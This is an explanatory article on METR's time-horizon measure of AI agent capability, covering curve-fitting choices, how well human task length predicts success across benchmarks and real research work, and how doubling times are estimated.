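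To test both versions, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the fifth, holding out each group in turn. They combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks to get 12 measures. Two of the scores were Barry's, and the other two test the horizons directly. A 50% horizon loses points whenever the agent fails a task shorter than the horizon or passes a longer one. An 80% horizon loses four times as many points for a failure on a shorter task as for a success on a longer one, because an agent should seldom fail below its 80% horizon.

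Both versions beat Barry's common-slope fit on all 12 measures, and that fit had beaten METR's standard method on 11 of them. The 12 measures use the same tasks and overlap heavily, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones all three fits were nearly the same. The flexible curve therefore changes the time horizons of older agents more than those of the latest ones. For some GPT-4-era agents, the new horizon was outside METR's 95% interval.

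### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The predictions are better mainly because *f*, which rises fairly steadily over most of the suite's range, is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it predicts too large a drop in success over this stretch.

Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only half a unit in total. An agent with a 2-minute horizon then needs to gain only half a unit of ability to reach a 30-minute horizon, which is 15 times as long. Another half unit extends its horizon only to 42 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon takes about 0.4 units of ability from 3 minutes to 30, but 3.3 units from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

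The true curve is less regular, but the comparison also holds in the real data. An agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to pass a task of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon. Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two problems. First, human time predicts success poorly within the flat stretch, so a longer horizon there needn't mean much more ability. Second, a tenfold increase in the horizon there doesn't mean the same as one elsewhere, so equal distances on METR's chart can represent unequal improvements.

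METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. According to Nguyen and Fithian's results, this is a reasonable approximation for most of the 17 doublings in the task suite, but a poor one for the nearly four doublings between 2 and 30 minutes.

The cause is unclear, because Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given. Tasks in this range may be about equally hard for agents, or their recorded lengths may be misleading. People's times on short tasks include a lot of time spent reading instructions, so two tasks recorded at 6 and 12 minutes may involve similar amounts of work beyond that. New human timings that exclude the reading would help settle the question, but more agent runs would not.

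### Repeated runs that agree too often

Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often an agent's runs at the same task all had the same result. An agent with an even chance of success on each of eight independent runs would pass all eight or fail all eight less than 1% of the time, while an agent with a 99% chance on each run would pass all eight 92% of the time. Most tasks are much easier or much harder for an agent than tasks at its horizon, so we should expect many sets of runs to have uniform results. Using the success rates from the common-slope fit, Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of sets would be uniform, but 83% were.

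Something about the particular agent and task must therefore affect all the runs together. A task's general difficulty can't fully explain the agreement between runs, because one agent may know the necessary tool while an equally able agent does not. The fuller version includes a separate number for how much an agent's runs at the same task agree, so that its eighth run counts for much less than its first. METR's averaging of repeated runs partly addresses the same problem.

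### Typical tasks and average success

If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, there are two success curves. One gives the agent's chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, and the other gives its chance on a task picked at random from all those of that length. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls them "typical" and "marginal". Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon by the average over all tasks, so after estimating the difficulties, they average the success rates over the whole spread of difficulties.

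Suppose an agent has a typical-task horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. Suppose also that a third of all tasks are typical for their length, a third are as easy as typical tasks one eighth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks eight times as long.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Typical tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 82% |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 88% | 27% | 71% |
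| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 73% | 12% | 1% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 18% |

Averaging over easy, typical and hard tasks flattens the curve. Among short tasks, the agent succeeds at nearly all the easy and typical ones, so the easy ones can't raise the average much, while the hard ones lower it a lot. Among long tasks, the agent fails nearly all the typical ones, so the easy ones raise the average a lot and the hard ones can barely lower it. Between 15 minutes and one hour, the slope of the averaged curve is about 0.46, less than half the slope for each kind of task.

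Both curves have a 50% horizon of one hour because the easy and hard tasks balance exactly. The 80% horizon is 23 minutes on the curve for typical tasks but about 8 minutes on the averaged curve. Users need the averaged figure unless they can tell easy tasks from hard ones, in which case a separate curve for each kind is better.

Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and are about ten times too long for tasks picked at random. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 15 minutes, while Moss's joint model of agents and tasks put it at 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for tasks picked at random. METR staff replied in the comments that their fit is closer to an average over tasks, because it uses the results of every task at each length, easy or hard. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's figures typical, but doubted that they were a true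 average.

METR's reply is convincing on this point. A logistic curve fitted to the invented agent's results would follow the last column of the table, not the middle one, because the fit doesn't estimate each task's difficulty and so can't describe a typical task. It is still uncertain how widely difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. For an agent that one METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's average gave an 80% horizon of 5 minutes and METR's fit gave 42 minutes.

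A statistician who works with METR had also built a model that averages over difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had made the spread of difficulty too wide by treating staff estimates of task length like measured times. An error in an estimated length then makes the task look unusually hard or easy for agents. If he is right, timing more people on the long tasks would narrow the disagreement, because it would separate errors in length from real differences in difficulty.

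### An ability score expressed in minutes

The fuller version gives each agent an ability score, *α*, which doesn't need converting into time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the leading agents' scores by choosing a starting point and a unit, then compared them with the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The scores matched almost exactly, accounting for 99.6% of the variation in METR's figures (R² = 0.996). The fuller version's time horizons matched METR's less well.

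The R² is high partly because the horizons span such a wide range. If the logarithms of the horizons had a standard deviation of four doublings, for example, the unexplained 0.4% of the variation would still leave typical differences of about a quarter of a doubling, or 19%. The abilities matched METR's horizons better than the model's own horizons did, which is more informative than the high R².

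METR fits its curve to an agent's results on all 228 tasks, so even tasks far from the 50% point help to locate the agent's horizon. The flat stretch covers only part of the suite, so it has little effect on the agent's overall position on a straight-line scale. But finding the actual length at which the agent's success rate is 50% requires converting ability back into time, and in the flat stretch a small difference in ability becomes a large difference in length.

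METR's headline number is therefore closer to a general ability score expressed in minutes than to a direct measurement of the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. For most agents the two nearly agree. For an agent with a published horizon of 8 minutes, the number works well for comparing it with other agents but is a poor guide to which tasks it passes half the time.

This also fits the finding in *How to game the METR plot* that overall scores alone reproduce the exponential trend. A plain score contains most of the information about which agent is more capable. Human time adds a unit for expressing that capability, but the unit is only as reliable as the conversion from minutes to difficulty.

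### What holds under every curve

Horizons still grow rapidly under all of these changes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential. The flat stretch mainly changes the horizons of agents in the middle of the series, so it affects the apparent growth rate in the GPT-4 era more than the growth from the earliest agents to the latest.

Changing the human times gives a similar result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and their doubling time. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Taking people's failed attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler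 couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger baseliners to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

The order of the agents is also fairly reliable when their abilities are far apart. With a common slope, an agent with greater ability has a longer horizon at every success rate, whether *f* is straight or curved. With separate slopes, one agent can have a longer horizon than another at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. Such reversals deserve little trust because separate slopes predict worse than a common slope.

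Time horizons at high success rates are much less certain than the 50% horizon. An agent's 80% horizon can double under another reasonable curve and change far more under different assumptions about task difficulty. Its 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. That choice can also change the 50% horizon from 8 hours to 12 for an agent such as Opus 4.6, whose horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

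## Checking whether human time predicts success in other work

METR can use human time as a scale for software tasks because agents fail more often as those tasks get longer. Other kinds of work must show the same pattern before anyone can sensibly measure a time horizon for them. If an agent passes 55% of ten-minute tasks and 49% of ten-hour tasks, a fitted curve still crosses 50% somewhere, but the curve is so flat that small chance differences in the results could move the crossing from hours to weeks.

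Such errors change the horizon more when the slope is shallower. Suppose a study's estimate of an agent's success rate is off by 5 percentage points near 50%, which is 0.2 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, about the average on METR's original suite, the horizon is off by a third of a doubling, or 26%. With a slope of 0.08, it is off by two and a half doublings, almost a factor of six.

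METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) looks for time horizons in other kinds of work. It excludes a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, an agent that passes 60% of tasks of one length passes about 40% of tasks ten times as long. At 0.6, it passes only 17% of the longer tasks. The cut-off is a judgement call, but some cut-off is necessary because the fitting software will produce a horizon from almost any data.

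### Nine existing benchmarks

METR chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and at least a rough indication of how long the tasks take people. The study covered competition programming, mathematics contests, science questions, bug fixing, computer use, self-driving and questions about videos.

Some benchmarks have separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions, so METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood. Others have only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average over all the benchmark's task lengths matched the model's score. METR also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

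The table applies this shortcut to an invented benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks.

| Overall score | 50% horizon, assuming a slope of 0.6 | 50% horizon, if the slope is really 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 95% | 47 hours | 12 hours |

The assumed slope has little effect on the estimated horizon when the horizon is in the middle of the benchmark's range, but a large effect when a model passes nearly every task. METR found that the shortcut greatly exaggerated the horizon of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. The model's overall score there was high, and the benchmark's true slope is well above 0.6. On METR's own suite, where the slope is about 0.6, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the standard method's and always within a factor of two.

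A more basic weakness of the shortcut is that it assumes success falls with human time, which is what the study needed to test. METR had no results for individual tasks in OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of computer use, or in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its horizons for these benchmarks therefore rely on this assumption and are not evidence for it.

Many of the human times were rough too. For Mock AIME, which imitates a three-hour American mathematics contest with 15 questions, Thomas Kwa drew on his experience of taking the real contest four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and divided the three hours accordingly. For MATH he timed himself. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people completed only 72% of the tasks. This partly accounts for human failures, which METR ignores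 on its own suite.

### Where length predicted success

Human time predicted success well in competition programming. The slopes on LiveCodeBench were steep and similar for weak and strong models. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's hard problems are hard in other ways besides taking longer. If so, length predicts success partly because it correlates with other kinds of difficulty, which is fine for prediction as long as the correlation holds. Mock AIME also had a consistent slope.

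Results were less consistent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that take people longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro barely did. The benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of human times, so the pattern is noisy. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few remaining failures may also be due more to wrong answer keys than to how long the questions take people.

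Video length predicted success poorly on Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in these groups last 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.14. At that slope, success would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, far longer than any in the benchmark.

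One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, since the questions stay about the same length.

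This result is weaker evidence against human time than it might seem, because nobody timed people on the questions. Video length did not predict success, but it is a poor substitute for human time, since someone who can skip through a video may answer a question about an hour of footage in two minutes. Price was another poor substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive jobs.

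| Kind of work | Benchmark | Does success fall as tasks lengthen? | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | LiveCodeBench | Strongly | 2 to 6 months |
| Mathematics contests | Mock AIME | Yes | About 3 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | For weaker models, hardly for the strongest | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld | Unknown, METR had only overall scores | Similar to software |
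| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Hardly | None calculated |

In spring 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science, while computer use was about two years behind. Those horizons are now out of date, and the doubling times are of more lasting interest. The doubling times ranged from about 3 months for Mock AIME to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, for which METR used a different method. No domain showed growth slower than exponential.

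METR gives a reason to doubt this apparent agreement. Researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect to improve soon, in which case a survey of benchmarks would miss skills that are improving slowly. The survey also barely covered management or nursing, which METR says are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since used the method to estimate agents' time horizons for cybersecurity work. This extends the method less than applying it to mathematics or video does, because METR's own suite already includes cybersecurity tasks.

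### Messier tasks

A task can also be hard because it is "messy", meaning that it has some of the complications of ordinary work that tests usually leave out. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of these complications, including working with a limited resource, facing a novel situation, coordinating with others in real time and being able to make irreversible mistakes. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score by counting how many of the 16 it had.

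Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, making a task one and a half times as long has roughly the same effect on an agent near its horizon. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can therefore be very different in difficulty for an agent.

The trend was more reassuring, because agents improved at a similar pace on the messier half of the tasks and the less messy half. If messiness only shortens every agent's horizon by the same factor, the horizon still doubles at the same rate.

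However, even the messier half wasn't very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result can't simply be extrapolated to such work. At 8 percentage points per complication, a task with a score of 12 would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average one, which would be below zero for most agents. The analysis is good evidence that messiness lowers success rates, but it isn't enough to resolve whether the tasks are too artificial to represent real jobs, a complaint Witkin also makes.

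### Sixty thousand judgements by workers

A much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found only a weak link between task length and success. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected about 12,000 concrete examples of more than 6,600 tasks and had five language models from a pool of 41 attempt each example.

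People with experience of the work estimated how long each example takes and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view them. A rating of 7 means the answer is good enough to use without edits, and Mertens and colleagues counted ratings of 7 or higher as successes. The models succeeded on 60% of examples. They matched an average worker on 49.7% and did better on 27%.

With *t* as the human time in minutes, the curve for all the models together is:

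ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *t*

A tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60% down to about 53%. The slope per doubling is 0.08, a third of METR's minimum. The curve implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds, which shows why METR has a minimum.

Mertens and colleagues describe progress as a "crashing wave" when the success curve is steep, meaning that agents go from failing most tasks of a given length to passing most of them within a short time. They call it a "rising tide" when the curve is flat and success rates at every task length rise together. The table shows the same improvement, a gain of 0.6 in log-odds, for two invented agents that each start with a four-hour horizon.

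| | Slope of 0.6 | Slope of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks, before | 92% | 58% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks, before | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 64-hour tasks, before | 8% | 42% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks, after | 65% | 65% |
| 50% horizon, after | 8 hours | about 720 hours |

Both agents improve equally on four-hour tasks, but one agent's horizon doubles while the other's becomes 180 times as long, so doubling times from flat and steep curves can't be compared. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is a shorter doubling time than METR's, but each doubling corresponds to a gain of only about 2 percentage points in success. On tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate rose from 60% to just over 70% between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. They prefer to report that rise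 in success, which is the better measure when the curve is this flat.

The slope varied between occupations but was shallow in all of them. It was −0.39 per tenfold increase for personal care and −0.28 for management, while for healthcare practitioners and about half of the other groups it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For computer and mathematical work, the field closest to METR's own tasks, it was −0.29, or −0.09 per doubling. The kind of work alone therefore can't account for so large a disagreement with METR.

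Mertens and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. METR's suite has many tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99 per tenfold increase in human time. (METR's average of 0.6 per doubling equals about 2 per tenfold increase. The 1.08 is probably lower because it comes from fitting one curve to weak and strong agents together.) Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Fitting each model separately didn't make the curves much steeper.

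They think the most important difference may be in the tasks, since METR's mostly have one correct result while theirs are open-ended. The study's set-up probably matters at least as much. Each model received all the necessary information in its prompt and replied once, in at most 700 words. A job that takes a person a week often takes that long because they have to find information, open files and wait for colleagues, and the models had to do none of this. METR's agents have to carry out the whole task, with many chances to go wrong. Workers reading a finished answer may also miss errors that a test program would catch, especially in long analyses.

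The study therefore shows that human time is a bad scale when a long job is reduced to a single written answer, even in computing. It doesn't show that the same is true for agents that carry out long jobs in these occupations.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for work that its researchers actually gave to agents. Its November 2026 report compares March with October.

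| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In its September report, OpenAI described using an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions as successes or failures. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person, without timing anyone, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If uncertain outcomes are more common for open-ended work, the remaining tasks are easier to check than the researchers' work as a whole.

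The September report also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in to help. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had at least one such intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI changed its method between the reports, so the two sets of success rates aren't directly comparable.

Two points are enough to draw a logistic curve, but not to test whether it fits. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the October curve has a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The slope is well above METR's minimum of 0.25, so length seems to matter here. But the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks in the shorter group and depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

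Success rates varied more with the kind of work than with this difference in length, as in the gap between monitoring training runs and writing code to serve models. OpenAI also gives a success rate of 35% for launching training runs. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. Rates also differ across OpenAI's broader categories of work, for which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

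Because of such gaps, a change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate even if agents don't improve. Suppose agents always pass 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to serve models. If monitoring grows from a fifth of all requests to two fifths, overall success rises from 36% to 47%. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Such a change could also hide progress, because people tend to delegate harder work once they trust an agent with easy work. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

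### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Naam argues that records like OpenAI's contradict the horizons estimated from benchmarks. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Google has published a similar chart, but only for a single period. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than those estimates did.

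Naam's figure of 16 minutes matches the one from the two-point curve, but the match doesn't confirm either number. He raised OpenAI's reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, while the two-point curve uses the rates as published.

Naam's adjustment is reasonable, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. Suppose a tenth of all requests are impossible and the slope on the rest is 0.46. To pass 80% of all requests, an agent must pass 89% of the possible ones. Including the impossible requests then divides the 80% horizon by almost three, but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. Naam writes that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

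The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate. The 80% horizon of nearly 9 hours, 33 times his 16 minutes for OpenAI, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rule of thumb that five more points double the horizon, not from a METR measurement. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR's own measurements is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, although OpenAI's October agents were newer and might well have done better than Mythos Preview on METR's suite.

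Much of a fifteenfold gap could arise because the two scales time different people. METR's task lengths are for people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a task that takes one of them 16 minutes might take an outsider between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but replies that his gaps are much larger. A 33-fold gap divided by ten is still about threefold. Errors in the estimated lengths could account for some of what remains, because they flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon.

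A researcher's request to an agent is also often less clearly defined and harder to check than a benchmark task. Naam regards this as the reason to stop using benchmark horizons to describe real work. METR doesn't claim that its horizons describe real work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and its November update includes tasks that call for more judgement. Naam therefore has a strong objection to treating METR's figure as the length of research task that an agent can take over, but the objection doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

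His claim that the gap is growing matters more. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would lag about 20 months behind the benchmark. If the gap keeps widening, we can't use benchmark trends to predict progress on real work in this way.

OpenAI's published success rates don't settle this question. The table gives time horizons for March and October, each from a curve through two points. The upper rows use each month's own slope, and the lower rows use the average slope, 0.58, for both months.

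| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes, 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Separate slopes, 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Common slope, 50% horizon | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4 times |
| Common slope, 80% horizon | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4 times |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grows, much as Naam argues. With a common slope, it doubles every three and a half months, about as fast as METR's trend since 2024. A common slope predicts unseen results better than separate ones on METR's data, but it may not on OpenAI's, where the mix of tasks changed during the year. Naam also had success rates for shorter tasks, which are more informative about an 80% horizon than results for tasks longer than two hours, so his evidence on the level of that horizon is better than the two-point curves. His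 evidence on its growth covers only four months and can't separate the effect of better agents from that of harder requests.

A falling success rate on short tasks could mean that agents are unreliable, or that researchers now do the easy short tasks another way and delegate only the awkward ones. OpenAI could find out which by keeping a fixed set of its research tasks, timing people on them and giving the same set to each new agent.

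## Turning a series of horizons into a doubling time

METR's best-known chart plots each agent's 50% horizon against its model's release date, and METR fits a straight line to the chart to get a growth rate. The horizons come from the earlier logistic fits, which don't use dates, so a wrong release date would change the growth rate but none of the horizons.

With *d* as the release date, the line is:

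log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* · *d*

With base-2 logarithms, the slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*b* days. Kwa and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 0.693/*b*. They fit the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the agents' horizons and the line. They measure the gaps on the logarithmic scale, so a horizon twice as long as the line predicts counts as the same error whether it is 2 seconds or 2 hours.

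The table fits a line to five invented agents that came out a year apart.

| Release | 50% horizon | Doublings from 1 minute | Horizon on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 minute | 0 | 52 seconds |
| After 1 year | 4 minutes | 2 | 3.5 minutes |
| After 2 years | 8 minutes | 3 | 14 minutes |
| After 3 years | 64 minutes | 6 | 56 minutes |
| After 4 years | 256 minutes | 8 | 223 minutes |

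The line rises by two doublings a year, so the doubling time is six months. A line through only the last three agents gives 4.8 months. If the newest agent's horizon is really 512 minutes, the doubling time falls to 5.5 months using all five agents and to 4 months using the last three. An error in one agent's horizon changes the doubling time more when the window is short, and most when that agent is at either end of the line. This is a problem for METR because the newest agents have the least certain horizons.

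Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for agents from 2019 to early 2025 doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4-fold a year. The 80% horizon had almost the same doubling time, 204 days.

The first and last agents give a rough check on the regression's doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days. The regression gives a slower rate partly because o3 lies well above the line. Kwa and colleagues calculate a *p*-value of 0.006 for o3, so an agent would rarely land that far above the line by chance if the long-run trend still held. They took this as a sign that growth may have sped up in 2024.

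The interval of 166 to 240 days comes from the same bootstrap as the intervals for single agents. It is fairly narrow because agents share many of their errors, which move the whole line up or down without tilting it much. However, the resampling doesn't vary which agents or years are included, and the invented example shows that both choices can change the doubling time.

### Which agents and which dates

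The line is meant to follow the best agents of each period. Companies also release small, cheap models, and a year with many of those would pull the line down even if the best agents had kept improving. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models and 4 close to the frontier. When METR moved to TH1.1, it skipped some older models because they had been far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to change the trend.

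Choosing only agents that set a new record would introduce a different bias. An agent is more likely to set a record if METR has overestimated its horizon, and overestimates are larger near the top of the suite's range of task lengths, where the newest agents' horizons fall. The newest record-holders' estimated horizons would therefore tend to be too high, making the line too steep.

METR dates a model from the company's first public announcement. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the original models' announcement dates. Business decisions and safety testing affect when a company announces a model. If horizons double every four months, delaying a finished model's announcement by two months has the same effect on the chart as shortening its horizon by 29%.

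The series also has gaps. METR warns against treating its public page as a complete record of the most capable models, because testing one usually takes at least a week or two and METR can't test them all. In August 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. A few missing models could noticeably change a trend that starts in 2024, though they hardly affect a six-year trend.

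### Why METR fits an exponential

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. If the horizon had instead grown by the same number of minutes every year, it would have gained about 18 minutes a year between GPT-2 and o3, and reached about 73 minutes by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, had a horizon of about 4 minutes.

METR also tried a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either alternative. METR didn't try to fit a curve that eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

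This comparison used models released up to March 2025. The doubling times METR has published since then are shorter for later starting dates, as they would be on a hyperbolic curve. An exponential that became steeper in 2024 would produce the same pattern, and there are too few agents since then to tell the two apart with much confidence.

### From 207 days to 89

METR published new doubling times with TH1.1 in January 2026. The last column converts each one into yearly growth.

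| Suite | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| TH1.1, with older horizons for early models | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The same update therefore supports a growth rate of either about fourfold or seventeenfold a year, depending on the starting date. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means a doubling every 110 days, which is between METR's figures for growth since 2023 and since 2024.

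Part of the change from the original paper comes from the new suite. METR calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had one. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The trend since 2019 therefore combines the old suite's horizons for these models with the new suite's horizons for later ones, so any systematic difference between the suites changes the slope of the trend line.

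A new task suite can change the doubling time even when the models and their release dates stay the same. With the new suite, the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. The gap between them grew from four doublings to 5.6, so a doubling time calculated from this pair alone would be 29% shorter. The new tasks probably explain most of this change, rather than the new testing software.

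The January figures also predate METR's March correction of a fitting mistake, which mainly shortened the newest horizons. Cutting the newest invented agent's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction, lengthens the doubling time from the last three agents from 4.8 to 5.1 months. The real doubling time should change by a similarly modest amount, far too little to raise it from 89 days back to 196.

### A faster trend from the wrong clock

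Kwa and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from open-source software. For models from 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite.

The likely cause is the benchmark's estimated human times, which may be too short, mainly for the easy bugs. Suppose bugs listed at 10 minutes really take a contractor 30, while those listed at 2 hours do take 2 hours. If an agent's horizon rises from the easy group to the hard group over a year, it grows fourfold by the contractor's times, doubling every six months. By the listed times, it grows twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months.

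ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners. That bias would work in the opposite direction, making long tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the long trend resulted from combining very short tasks with much longer ones. They removed the SWAA tasks, fitted a line to agents from 2023 to 2025 and extended it back to 2019. The line agreed with the trend on the full suite, although growth in the later period was about 20% faster.

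### How strong is the evidence for a speed-up?

Lee gives rounded horizons for several agents after the move to TH1.1 and the March correction. Dividing the time between releases by the number of doublings gives a rough doubling time for each step.

| Step | Change in horizon | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
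| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3 months |

These figures suggest that growth accelerated twice, but the doubling time for the last step depends on Opus 4.6's horizon, which is very uncertain. If the true horizon is 8 hours, which is closer to the estimates that allow for errors in the human times, the doubling time is 4.2 months. It would be about 8 months at the lower end of METR's interval (5 hours) and a little over one month at the upper end (66 hours).

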